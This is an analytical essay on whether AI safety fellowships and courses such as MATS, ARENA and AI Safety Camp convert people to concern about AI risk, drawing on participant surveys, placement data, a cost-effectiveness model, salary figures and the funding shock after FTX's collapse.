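Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, interprets the 30% skeptically in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). She argues that people who would do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be reporting the quality of its selection as if it were the effect of its program.

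For this group, she is probably right about the career, and the stipend cannot have recruited them except as a signal. A mentor or a cohort of peers could still have changed what they worked on. Her argument also does not cover the other 70%, who say they would not have joined an unpaid program. They might have had the same beliefs but less money, or they might have cared less, and a question about pay cannot distinguish between these explanations.

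A comment under MATS's report on the winter 2023–24 cohort acknowledges that some scholars seem partly motivated by the money and status of a job at a leading AI company. It also cites mentors' ratings of scholars' commitment to reducing AI risk. The median rating was 8 out of 10, and 85% of scholars got at least 6. A 5 meant that a scholar was only partly motivated to reduce AI risk and might switch focus entirely "if it became too personally inconvenient".

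Mentors placed about one scholar in seven at or below that level. This cohort came after the pay cut, and the mentors who worked with its scholars each week saw nearly all of them as committed. But mentors had chosen these scholars themselves, and may have preferred applicants who seemed committed. A mentor's endorsement also counted towards a place in the extension. The ratings would be more useful if they could be compared with the same ratings for a cohort on a different stipend.

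### What MATS scholars would have done instead

At the start of the winter program, MATS asked scholars to complete the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…". About 24% said they would have been doing alignment research on their own, without a mentor, and 13% said they would have been doing it with a mentor. Another 21% expected to be working at a technology company in a job unrelated to alignment, and 13% expected to be taking classes.

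In total, 37% thought they would have been doing alignment research that winter anyway. One expected to be at Constellation's Astra Fellowship, a research program. MATS may well have improved these scholars' research or sped up their careers, but it can hardly have given them their interest in the subject. People do not usually spend a winter on unpaid or poorly paid research into a problem they think is unimportant.

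The 21% who would have been at technology companies may have taken a pay cut to come, in which case the stipend made the cut smaller and was hardly an inducement. One expected that they would otherwise have been a research engineer at an AI company, but admitted this might not have been realistic. If the program diverted someone like that from capabilities work, a donor might think the stipend well spent regardless of its effect on that person's beliefs.

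These answers have an advantage over the pay survey because scholars gave them at the start of the program, before they knew how it would turn out. They are still guesses by people who had just won a place that most applicants didn't get. The question was also about what scholars would have done without MATS, not without the stipend. A scholar who would have worked at a software company if MATS did not exist might still have been happy to attend it unpaid.

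MATS reports higher figures for the summer 2023 cohort. Scholars said they might otherwise have done independent research (50%), studied on their own (46%) or worked at a technology company (41%). They could choose several answers, so the differences between the two cohorts' figures probably reflect how the question was asked more than any difference between the scholars.

The MATS surveys dealt mostly with pay, skills and careers, but a few alumni volunteered comments about their commitment. One wrote in the 2024 survey that without the connections and the sense of community, "I likely wouldn't be as committed to building a career in AIS" (AI safety). Another said that being in the community made them more likely to direct big life decisions toward the problem. Both seem to have become more committed, and both credited other people. A third found the experience slightly negative and said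 it had "slowed down my interest and involvement", although they acknowledged that MATS was not the only cause.

When MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025, 123 responded. They most often credited the program with improving their research or technical skills (32 people), strengthening their résumés (30) and giving them professional connections (24). The tally does not include a change of mind about AI risk, though this may only be because MATS did not offer it as a choice. According to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

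The evidence on what MATS selects for is clearer. About 2,200 people applied for its summer cohort in 2026, and the organizers scored each on "theory-of-change alignment", which apparently rates how well the applicant's explanation of their work's benefits matches the program's aims. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that the top-scoring fifth of applicants were about four times as likely as the lowest-scoring fifth to end up on a mentor's ranked list. A randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

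Most of this effect came from the earlier stages, which removed many low-scoring applicants before any mentor looked at them. The number and length of an applicant's AI safety activities were weaker predictors. So MATS favors people who can already explain why their research would help, before it pays them anything. Some of them may only have learned to explain it well, but any survey of MATS scholars still starts from a group with a much larger share of believers than usual.

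### Surveys taken before and after

Asking people at the end of a program how their views have changed relies on their memory of what they used to think. Surveying them before and after avoids this. ARENA, an engineering course in London, has surveyed its participants this way in several recent cohorts. It covers their food, accommodation and travel, which is a milder inducement than a stipend from MATS.

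ARENA asks participants to rate, out of 10, their confidence that technical AI safety is the right career for them. The average rose from 7.9 to 8.4 in a 2025 cohort, from 8.3 to 8.7 among the 29 participants in January and February 2026, and from 7.4 to 8.7 among the 26 in May and June.

The participants were already fairly sure when they began, and they became a bit surer. ARENA has few opportunities to convert anyone, because it looks for applicants who are likely to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development, and it advertises in narrow channels to reach people who already know something about the field. Eight of the 26 participants in the latest cohort came from AI safety work or fellowships, and six had accepted full-time jobs in the field before the course began.

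Confidence in a career also differs from belief in a risk. Participants can become more confident because they turned out to be good at the work or met someone who might hire them, without worrying about AI any more than before. Conversely, ML Safety Scholars reduced some students' wish to do safety research, but only one of the 63 came away thinking the problem less important. Woodside did not see the reduced interest as a failure, since many students had joined to find out whether the work suited them.

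People may also use a scale differently after five weeks of training. ARENA checked for this in its questions on technical skill by asking participants afterwards how accurate their first ratings had been. In the January cohort, roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In the summer cohort, most thought their ratings had been about right, and a sizable minority thought they had been too low. The same could happen with beliefs. A student who said in week one that AI was "very dangerous" might feel, after reading the arguments properly, that she had not understood what "very dangerous" meant.

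TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a part-time course that teaches ARENA's material in Saturday sessions. After the course, TARA asked participants how motivated they were to pursue a career in AI safety compared with before it. As with the question at ML Safety Scholars, the comparison is weak because participants had to recall their earlier motivation. On average, participants estimated their chance of finishing the material alone at 41.8%, and nine of 19 estimated it at 30% or lower. Structure and company may therefore matter a lot to whether people complete such a course, apart from any payment.

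None of these surveys measured participants' belief in AI risk before and after a program that paid a stipend, and none had a comparison group. Thomas-Walters examined 17 programs, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot's courses and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or anyone else. Only two of the programs gave a response rate for the survey behind their main results.

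She quotes Jamie Bernardi, who used to run AI Safety Fundamentals at BlueDot, on why organizers find the problem so hard: "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic". The closest study she found within EA is a 2024 survey by Fodor and Tidmarsh of attendees at EAGx events (regional EA conferences). It compared how attendees changed over time with how a group of non-attendees changed. A conference is smaller than a fellowship and doesn't pay people to come, but the same design would work for a paid program.

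## What became of participants, and how good the promise of a career was

Former participants' careers are easier to check than their opinions, because anyone can look up where they work. But a list of alumni with jobs in AI safety also includes people who would have got those jobs without the program.

### AI Safety Camp's new researchers

AI Safety Camp has tried to leave those people out of the count. Since 2018 it has formed small teams that each spend about three months on a research project, in recent years part-time and online. When the camp was close to shutting down for lack of money, its organizers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess what it had achieved. In a fundraising update, the camp reported a preliminary finding by Arb that it created one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding.

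A later budget gives a rough idea of what share of participants this might be. For its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp wanted to raise $300,000 on top of about $21,000 it had left over, enough to run 40 projects and pay stipends. The camp under way at the time of the update had 130 participants on 26 projects, or five per project. At that ratio, 40 projects would involve about 200 people, at about $1,600 each. If each new researcher costs $12,000 to $30,000, then about one in every eight to 19 participants, or 5% to 13%, would be a new researcher. The rest would have entered the field anyway or never did. A camp without stipends costs much less per person, so the same calculation would give a smaller share.

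Arb seems to have mainly asked alumni what they thought of the camp and what they were doing now, according to one alumnus's comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. The alumnus also recalled that the records had omitted their team's follow-up grant until they told an organizer. Gaps like that make a program look less effective than it was, but asking grateful alumni how much the camp mattered probably makes it look more effective. One organizer had also asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni about the camp's importance to them, and admitted being unsure how many of them would have succeeded without it.

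Arb, too, had ties to the camp. One of its staff had taken part in early camps, so Arb put someone with no connection to the camp in charge of the evaluation. The organizer who explained this still thought the tie was reason enough to take the results "with a grain of salt". The camp's own list of positions its alumni have taken includes two founders of Arb, so Arb's count of the camp's successes could include its own founders.

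Alumni describe effects of very different sizes. The alumnus with the missing grant, by then at the safety organization Apollo Research, thought there was a good chance they would never have become a safety researcher without the camp. Another, from the 2021–22 edition, said only that it had influenced their decision to go deeper into the subject. A third, Ariel Gil, guessed that without the camp he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later. Only the first would clearly count as a new researcher, and even that person must have been interested enough to apply. Most of these comments come from people defending a camp that was about to close. One participant told the organizers they regretted joining because the time would have been better spent learning other things.

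The money probably didn't attract many of the participants. For the eleventh edition, the organizers planned to pay each team member $1,000 and each team leader $1,500 for three months, and only if they said it would help their work. One organizer liked the camp's unglamorous name because it put off applicants who wanted admiration or influence. The other said that many participants had already taken an introductory course or were professionals worried about AI, and that the camp got them from thinking about the problem to doing something about it. If so, the camp may have changed many participants' careers without changing what most of them believed about AI.

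### Where MATS alumni went

MATS has better-known alumni and pays them far more. In its 2024 survey, 78% of the 72 respondents described their current work as alignment research. This includes 49% who were working or interning on AI alignment or control and 29% who were doing research independently, which can mean anything from running a well-funded project to living on savings. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%.

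In the survey, only 8% of alumni who had got past the first round of a job application said that MATS had contributed nothing to their progress. When asked about their publications, 78% said that these "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, though "possibly" is a weak claim. MATS also quotes an alumnus who would probably not have gone into technical research without the program, and who was less than 70% sure that this was a change for the better. The alumnus did change career, but may have been just as worried about AI beforehand.

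The 2025 survey is harder to use. MATS published employment results by cohort for 106 of the 123 respondents. In each cohort, 83% to 100% worked at an AI safety organization, although the summary below the results gives "50–80%+". Between 50% and 100% of each cohort worked at a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. In total, 101 of the 106 were listed at a safety organization and 86 at a frontier lab, so at least 81 must have been counted in both categories. The analysts may have counted companies such as Anthropic as both, or they may have misclassified some responses. Either way, the figures don't show how many alumni joined an AI company or what they did there.

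MATS says in its advertisement for the summer 2026 program that about 80% of its 446 past fellows now work directly in AI safety or security, and that about 10% have co-founded a startup in the field. Ryan Kidd, the program's co-executive director, gave the same 80% figure in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He called these permanent jobs but explained that some of the fellows were independent researchers on grants. Most people would not call a job permanent if the income depends on the next grant from Coefficient Giving.

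### Why high placement is weak evidence of conversion

Selection may account for much of the high placement rate at MATS. The program favors applicants who can already explain how their research would help, and 37% of scholars in one winter cohort expected they would have been doing alignment research anyway.

A program that recruited skeptics might well convert more people despite a lower placement rate. Weronika Zurek similarly writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, that fellows less committed to the mission are less likely to stay, but that the program makes a bigger difference when they do. Suppose one fellowship admits 100 convinced applicants and places 80, 70 of whom would have found such jobs anyway. Another admits 100 people who are merely curious and places 30, five of whom would have found such jobs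 anyway. The first fellowship has brought 10 people into the field and the second has brought in 25, but a donor comparing placement rates would choose the first.

Programs also claim some of the same successes. MATS names Apollo Research first among the organizations its alumni co-founded, and one alumnus wrote in the 2024 survey that Apollo would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp's list of alumni positions includes two Apollo founders and four other jobs at Apollo. Timaeus and Leap Labs are also on both programs' lists. Both programs could be right, because a founder may have needed the camp to get started and MATS to go further. But if each program divides its costs by the number of founders it helped, a founder who attended both is counted twice, and donors pay both amounts for that one founder.

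Chris Clay has assembled more than 600 profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, the largest such collection. He found that around 80% were still in the field, though he judged this quickly, by eye and without a formal definition. More than 200 of the profiles are of MATS alumni, so the similarity to MATS's own figure is not very surprising. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* lists as an open question how many alumni still work in AI safety one, two or three years after a fellowship. An answer would help distinguish people with a lasting commitment from those who took the first job on offer. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* notes that Clay also asked for someone to find out what proportion would have entered the field without a fellowship, which he called "The Golden Egg". Nobody appears to have done so.

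### The Center for AI Safety's model

The Center for AI Safety tried to quantify that missing comparison. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) compares four ways of spending money on students: the Atlas Fellowship, ML Safety Scholars, an expensive and intensive student group at a top university (a composite of real groups), and stipends for undergraduates who have found a safety research opportunity.

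The model measures research in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time research done now by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, at the peak of their productivity. The research must be as relevant to safety as work on adversarial robustness, which aims to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. More relevant topics count for more. In the model, an hour of a professor's research counts ten times as much as an hour of a scientist's, and an hour of a PhD student's or engineer's counts a tenth as much as a scientist's.

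For each participant, the modelers calculated:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

"Scientist-equivalence" combines a participant's chance of getting each kind of research job with the value assigned to that job. The integral adds up the work over 60 years. The modelers estimated a program's benefit as its participants' QARYs with the program minus their QARYs without it.

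In their example, a program spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. With the program, they would work on adversarial robustness; without it, they would work on topics unrelated to safety. Each student is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the program produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars. If half the students would have chosen adversarial robustness anyway, the program would produce only 5.8 QARYs, or 29 per million dollars, even though it ran the same way and its graduates had the same careers.

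The next table gives the final results for the real programs. The participant numbers are approximate because they are calculated from an intermediate step in the model, in which every participant is still worth 1.16 QARYs.

| Program | Cost | Participants | Cost per participant | QARYs in total | QARYs per participant | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | about 110 | about $80,000 | 43 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
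| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | about 55 | about $6,000 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 19 |
| Student group | $350,000 | about 155 | about $2,300 | 50 | 0.3 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | about 24 | about $2,100 | 17 | 0.7 | 340 |

In the model, undergraduate stipends are 18 times as cost-effective as ML Safety Scholars. A factor of three comes from their lower cost, about a third as much per student. The other factor of six comes from how much the modelers thought each program would change a student's career. For undergraduate stipends, that estimate is a guess about people who already had a safety research opportunity when they received the money. If half of the projected benefit would have happened without the stipend, the score for stipends would fall to 170, the same as for paying a talented scientist for a year. If about 94% would have happened anyway, the score would fall to the level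 of ML Safety Scholars.

The modelers assumed that students in ML Safety Scholars and in the student group would have worked on equally relevant topics if neither program had existed. They attribute ML Safety Scholars' low score mainly to the small change they expected it to make to the relevance of students' later research. That estimate is consistent with the fact that many of its students already knew about AI safety, but the modelers did not base it on tracking similar students who did not take part.

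The modelers describe most of their inputs as first-pass guesses, made quickly and then adjusted until they were consistent. The organizers of Atlas were too busy to discuss the inputs for their program, so the modelers leaned towards optimism when they were very unsure. One commenter asked which of the crucial inputs came from evidence, such as feedback surveys, and which from the Center's own views. It was a good question, because the modelers estimated that switching between two plausible views about which research matters could change a result a thousandfold.

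Atlas came last partly because of its $50,000 scholarships and partly because its participants were still at school. The model discounts research by 20% for every year it lies in the future, so a year's work starting eight years from now counts for about a sixth of a year's work today. Someone who expected dangerous AI to take decades might use a lower rate. But the discount affected all four programs, and the modelers found that changing it mostly did not change their ranking. The exception was the student group, which came first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones, because some of its members were PhD students who would be doing research soon.

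The model does not include beliefs, so a student who moves to a relevant topic because she fears a catastrophe counts as much as one who moves because it pays. That may be reasonable for a funder who only wants the research done, although the second student might leave for a better-paid job on something else.

### What safety jobs pay

In 2026 that better offer would probably have to come from outside the nonprofits. Kidd said in January that people who work on safety at the frontier labs give up nothing, because the labs pay safety teams the same rates as everyone else. He thought a junior software engineer there could expect around $350,000 a year. He guessed, without private data, that people at middle levels and above made over a million dollars, even on safety teams.

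Pay varies much more among nonprofits. Kidd believed that METR, which measures what AI systems can do, offered more than $300,000 for most roles. He put research scientists at FAR AI, another safety nonprofit, at between $100,000 and $170,000, though he said their pay might have improved since. He called the gap between nonprofit and company pay a nonprofit tax rather than a safety tax, because nonprofits cannot offer shares. These are one person's estimates, given in conversation, but he spends much of his time talking to the people who hire.

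The stipends are small compared with these salaries. MATS paid $15,000 for its summer 2026 program, and a junior job at a frontier lab would pay that in just over two weeks. A student choosing a fellowship for the money should care much more about the job that might follow than about the stipend. If students think this way, a program could cut its stipend to zero and still attract people with no particular interest in AI risk, as long as its alumni kept getting jobs at AI companies.

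The salaries also affect what can be inferred about people's motives from the jobs they take. An engineer who joins a frontier lab's safety team may be deeply worried about AI, but has made no financial sacrifice that would show it. Someone who turns down $350,000 there for $170,000 at FAR AI gives up $180,000 a year. Belief in the cause is a likely reason, but so are freedom to choose one's research, dislike of the company, and a partner's job in another city.

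### How many people the field can hire

Most newcomers will find it hard to get any of these jobs. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, and puts the acceptance rate of many fellowships below 3%. Kidd cites an estimate that the AI safety field grows by about 25% a year. At that rate, the field would already need 8,000 to 10,000 people to absorb that many fellows through growth alone, and it is probably a good deal smaller. Some fellows have jobs or degrees to return to, others go on to another fellowship, and some jobs open up when people leave. Even so, most fellowships seem unlikely to match the 80% that MATS reports.

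Demand for places is growing much faster than the field. Kidd says that applications to MATS rise by 40% to 70% a year, and he believed that BlueDot's were growing by around 370%. But he also says there will always be jobs for the best people. Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, and hiring managers kept telling him that they needed people and had the money to hire them, but could not find good enough candidates.

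Both are possible because organizations want people who need little supervision. Kidd had heard of a manager on Anthropic's alignment science team with 18 people reporting to them, which leaves little time to train beginners. Zurek found the same shortage of experienced researchers and expects the need for junior ones to keep falling. An applicant who can already lead a project may find several openings, while one who has just finished a first course may find practically none.

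Some unsuccessful applicants have written about their experience. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* (2025) describes its writer's full-time move into AI safety, which began in March 2025. After spending about seven months mostly on applications, the writer concluded that "entry-level" positions were practically impossible for entry-level people to get. The writer advises others in the same position to stop applying and start their own projects, provided they have enough savings. In *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (2025), the writer describes applying to "fellowship after fellowship without success" for six months after the Non-Trivial Fellowship.

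A commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* blames the way groups recruit. A university group gets a young person excited about AI safety and urges them to make a career of it, partly because so few people work on the problem. The person tries to help but has one application after another rejected. A field can have both few people working in it and few jobs, but recruiters are likely to mention only the shortage of people.

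Rejection could be a useful test of belief, because people who took up the idea of AI risk for the career it seemed to offer should lose interest once that career looks out of reach. The people who wrote these two posts stayed interested enough to write about the problem at length. But people who lost interest after several rejections have little reason to post on the field's forums, and nobody seems to have looked for them.

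### Fellowships as a way to hire

The career prospect is most concrete when the employer runs the fellowship itself. Anthropic says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on AI safety, and that it helped many more into safety work elsewhere. Its job listing instead gives the share who received offers, which is over 40%. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, a June 2026 article for job seekers, reports offer rates of 25% to 50% across cohorts. All three figures could be accurate, and if the first two refer to the same cohorts, most fellows who received an offer accepted it.

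If a fellow has a 40% chance of a job that pays $350,000, that chance is worth an average of $140,000 in the first year, about twice the roughly $67,000 that the whole fellowship pays. This comparison exaggerates the attraction, because a fellow good enough to get such an offer could probably find well-paid work elsewhere. It also applies only to people who get in. Kidd thought the acceptance rate was around 2%, which would give an applicant less than a 1% chance of getting an offer.

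For the company, a four-month fellowship is a long job interview that also produces research. Fellows who aren't worried about catastrophic risks therefore have a reason not to say so during the program, since it could hurt their chances of being hired.

The Anthropic program is also no longer only about safety. The tracks that USC Viterbi lists for January 2027 include reinforcement learning (training AI systems by rewarding them for success) and the performance of machine-learning systems. Both can serve safety research, but both are also central to making AI systems more powerful. A student could complete one of these tracks in a program that began as a way into safety, take a job at Anthropic and spend her career on capabilities work without changing her views.

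### Alumni in capabilities work

Counts of how many alumni have gone into capabilities work vary with who is counting and when. In the 2024 MATS survey, it was one of 72 respondents, or 1.4%. MATS had first reported 7%, then corrected the figure because it included people outside the survey's scope. MATS named three alumni from the relevant cohorts who had ticked the capabilities box, two of whom replied too late to count. By their own descriptions, one was on Anthropic's pretraining team and another did "alignment and pretraining" there. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The third was involved in startups meant to improve AI safety, and so hardly seems to belong on the list.

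The program's more recent career data suggest that a larger share of alumni work on capabilities than its 2024 survey did. Alumni in safety roles outnumber those in capabilities roles by about eight to one. If 80% are in safety, about 10% work on capabilities, or about 45 of 446 fellows. Some of the increase may be real, since AI companies have been hiring fast and paying more. But the 2024 survey may also have undercounted alumni in capabilities work, because only 46% of alumni responded and those working on capabilities may have been less inclined to answer a survey from an AI safety program.

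Clay's estimate of 4.5%, or around 30 fellows, appears to be the share of people in his dataset who worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. That is less than half the 10% implied by the MATS data. Clay offered to revisit the number if the details were important, so it is best to treat it as a rough count.

The counts also depend on how a program judges the companies. Alumni on a frontier lab's safety team generally told MATS that they worked on alignment. AI Safety Camp includes one OpenAI job in its list of alumni positions, but says underneath that it considers such positions harmful on balance and has serious concerns about jobs at other companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. A MATS graduate on OpenAI's safety team, whom MATS would include in its 80%, could be a failure of the program by the camp's standard.

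A move into capabilities work is some evidence that a person never held the AI risk belief, or has lost it. But someone can help train Anthropic's models because they believe advanced AI is coming anyway and a careful company should be among the first to build it. Others may want to learn how the largest systems work before returning to safety research. One alumnus who was about to join a safety team at Anthropic listed "career capital, savings, etc." among the reasons, alongside useful alignment work. Many people have several motives for taking a job, and they may not know which one was decisive.

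Leaving the field is just as hard to interpret. One respondent to the 2024 survey was a postdoctoral researcher on unrelated topics who still thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had been applying for safety jobs for years, with constraints that ruled out many of them, and had begun to doubt that they personally would make much difference. Both would count as losses in a career record, although neither had stopped caring about the problem.

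The published records list the jobs people took but not the ones they turned down. Knowing both would be more informative. If an alumnus had two offers from the same company at the same salary, one on safety and one on capabilities, taking the safety job would show a preference, though it could be for the research or the colleagues. Taking a safety job at half the pay would be stronger evidence of belief.

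## What happened when funding contracted

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and over the next year several AI safety programs had much less to offer. This resembles what economists call a *natural experiment*, in which an outside event changes people's circumstances and researchers compare their behavior before and after. Grantees' concern about AI had no part in FTX's failure, so if people then lost interest in the field, the loss of funding would be an obvious possible cause.

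### What to expect if money was the draw

If people came mainly for the money, applications, attendance and professed belief should have fallen when funding fell. If the money mainly supported people who were already convinced, they should have kept applying and believing, but with less time for the work, because some would have needed other jobs, and fewer places to do it.

Attendance is a poor guide, because it should fall whether or not people lose interest. A fellowship that can afford 45 places instead of 60 will have 15 fewer fellows even if everyone still wants to come. Applications are more informative, and comparing the same people's beliefs before and after November 2022 would be more informative still.

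In the MATS alumni survey, about 15% of alumni wanted more than the $30 an hour that MATS later paid, and 65% would not have attended unpaid. If applicants resemble alumni, a program that cuts its rate from $40 to $30 might lose up to 15% of them, and a program that stops paying might lose most of them, including people who believe in the work but need the income. A modest fall in applications would therefore fit almost any view of people's motives. A rise would count against the view that money was the main draw, unless something else was attracting applicants at the same time.

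People already in the field are a separate case from newcomers. A student who joined a reading group for $500 in 2021 and found the readings persuasive may well still believe them in 2023, when nobody is paying her. If she stayed, it would show that her belief can survive without the money, but the money would still have recruited her.

### The Future Fund's unpaid promises

The FTX Future Fund lasted nine months. By June 2022 it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the Reuters report *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023), which drew on archived copies of the fund's website. On the day of FTX's bankruptcy, the fund's team, including MacAskill and Aschenbrenner, announced that they had resigned and that the fund would probably not honor its commitments.

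Some people lost money they had planned their lives around. Korbinian Kettnaker had just begun a four-year PhD at Cambridge in the philosophy of computer science, relying on a Future Fund grant of $158,000 for his fees and living costs. The grant had not arrived by November. His college gave him until January 31 to find other funding, and when he could not, he asked to put his place on hold and left the next day. His leaving does not show whether he wanted to do the work anyway and needed money to do it, or wanted a paid PhD. Howcroft's article covers his finances and does not discuss his views on AI.

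Others had already received their grants and feared having to repay them. Under US bankruptcy law, a court can order people to return payments made in the 90 days before a filing. In February 2023, FTX asked recipients of its money to return it by the end of the month and warned that it might sue those who did not, though it did not mention the Future Fund by name. One student was trying to return a grant of more than $150,000. The student guessed from the numbers in online groups that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of larger sums had contacted him, that none he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and that many planned to wait and see.

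People who had joined mainly for the money had good reason to leave in early 2023. The largest new funder was gone, and its grantees might have to repay past grants. A useful study would have asked those grantees, then and a few years later, what they were working on and how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

### A shortage of small grants

The Future Fund's collapse also put pressure on the Long-Term Future Fund, the usual source of money for individuals. In its payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's managers said they had raised their standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available for the field. Under the new standard, they would have turned down 28% of their grants from earlier that year. They then put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that still met it.

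Out of 100 grants like those the fund made in early 2022, the higher standard would have ruled out 28 and the hold would have delayed about 29 more, leaving about 43 to go ahead at once. By July 2023 the fund had under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending.

In August 2023, the fund managers Linch and calebp (their forum names) published *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, which asked the public for help. They attributed much of the shortage to the FTX crash, and some of it to the poor performance of technology shares and cryptocurrencies, which had left individual donors with less to give. Open Philanthropy, which had provided 40–45% of the fund's money in 2022, was also replacing its guaranteed support with an offer to add $2 to every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million.

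The appeal worked fairly quickly. By mid-September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* still put its gap over the following six months at $450,000 a month, or $2.7 million in total. That would support about 34 researchers for a year at $80,000 each, the amount per researcher that Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research estimated from the fund's grants. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, donors had used up the $3.5 million match by December 21. The match added two dollars for every dollar donated, so donors must have given at least $1.75 million, and the fund had received at least $5.25 million of the $6.2 million it had wanted for six months.

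The field as a whole was less short of money. Open Philanthropy planned to increase its giving across all causes from $650 million to $700 million in 2023. In 2022 it had spent more than $70 million on AI safety, while the Long-Term Future Fund had spent about $5 million. But Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was $239,000, compared with $19,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund. Established research groups could get through 2023 more easily than students who needed a few months' rent.

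Even among individuals, the shortage affected some more than others. Bergal and colleagues include a $220,000 grant to Alexander Turner, an experienced alignment researcher, for a year's work. The fund had approved the grant but not yet paid it. Oliver Habryka, the manager who assessed it, usually set stipends 30% below what industry would pay. He wanted them high enough that talented people would not simply take industry jobs, but low enough to avoid "grifter problems", in which people seek grants because they expect little supervision.

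After FTX collapsed, Habryka was undecided about whether the fund should cut stipends much further, which would make it "lose out on a bunch of talent" but leave it better prepared for the next shock. He also thought that public concern about AI might bring so many people into the field that wages would fall anyway. His worry about losing talent suggests he thought many grantees would not do the work for much less money. He did not necessarily think they were unconvinced of the danger, since people can believe that AI may kill everyone and still refuse to live on a third of their old salary.

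### Programs that closed or cut back

The Center for AI Safety did not repeat ML Safety Scholars, the summer program the Future Fund had paid for. In 2023 it instead offered Intro to ML Safety, a part-time course with a stipend of $500 rather than $4,500. The loss of the funder probably explains the change, although problems with plagiarism and dropouts may also have discouraged the organizers from running another summer program.

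Comparing applications for the two programs would not isolate the effect of the stipend. The later course was closed to beginners, whom ML Safety Scholars had welcomed. It also took between 40 and 80 hours in total instead of roughly 300, so a student with a summer job could manage it without needing a stipend to live on.

The Atlas Fellowship lost one of its two original funders but did not close at once. It had brought 111 school students from 18 countries to its programs in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave it more support that December and another $2 million in April 2023. Atlas ran again that summer but cut its scholarships to $10,000, and it offered $1,000 to up to 100 finalists who did not get a place. It also promised applicants a special focus on artificial intelligence that year.

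When the Atlas Fellowship (2023) announced in November that it was winding down, its co-founder Jonas gave several reasons. He had hoped to take hundreds of students a year, but funders now seemed unlikely to support that. The program had also helped its students less than he had hoped. And he and other staff thought they could do more good by working on AI safety, because AI was advancing so fast. He did not mention a shortage of applicants. The staff, at least, were moving towards AI safety as funding for young people's programs was shrinking, though this was not necessarily a sacrifice, because safety jobs at AI companies paid well.

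Lack of money did more direct damage to AI Safety Support, the nonprofit that paid stipends to MATS scholars. It also ran a newsletter and gave newcomers coaching and advice, and its head paused this work indefinitely. The nonprofit had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and run out of money while waiting for an answer. The head learned only later that the fund had delayed the decision because it was short of money. A donor who could have paid for a whole year had held back, assuming the fund hadn't answered because it had doubts about the project.

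So a shortage at one fund also discouraged a donor who had money to give. By the time the misunderstanding came to light, the head was burnt out and no longer wanted to run the project, even with funding. The head stayed in the field, however, and a commenter on the announcement mentions their new venture, Ashgro, which handles administration for AI safety projects. The charity behind AI Safety Support also continued its other work, including MATS stipends the following winter.

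The effect on student groups is harder to trace. One of their funders was the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build the EA movement. Open Philanthropy had supplied 84% of the fund's money in 2022. In 2023 the fund wanted to spend about $5 million over six months and was short by $550,000 a month, or about two thirds of what it wanted to spend. The Long-Term Future Fund's gap was smaller, at a little over two fifths. Some of the groups and their organizers must have had less money that year, but Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, was still funding university groups in 2025.

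If these gaps are representative, funding for introducing people to AI safety ideas fell more than funding for research. That matters because a payment could most easily attract unconvinced people to reading groups. But the best figures on applications come from later-stage programs, whose applicants had usually heard the arguments already.

### Applications kept rising

The Long-Term Future Fund received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022, and 90 in the first part of 2023. Most of the growth came while money was plentiful, as one would expect if money attracts applicants. But applications kept growing after the fund raised its standard and began holding back grants.

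Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund may have grown partly because money was short. People who would have asked the Future Fund for a grant in 2022 had to go elsewhere in 2023, and the Long-Term Future Fund accepted applications at any time. Its applications could therefore have risen even if no more people were seeking grants overall. Grant applications also measure how many people want money, which is different from how many are interested in AI safety.

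AI Safety Camp is a better test in one respect, since it mainly offers a team and a project. Excluding project leads, it had 32 participants in its fourth edition, in 2020, and 130 in its ninth, in early 2024, according to Arb's full evaluation, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024). Participation therefore quadrupled between a year before the funding boom and a year after it ended.

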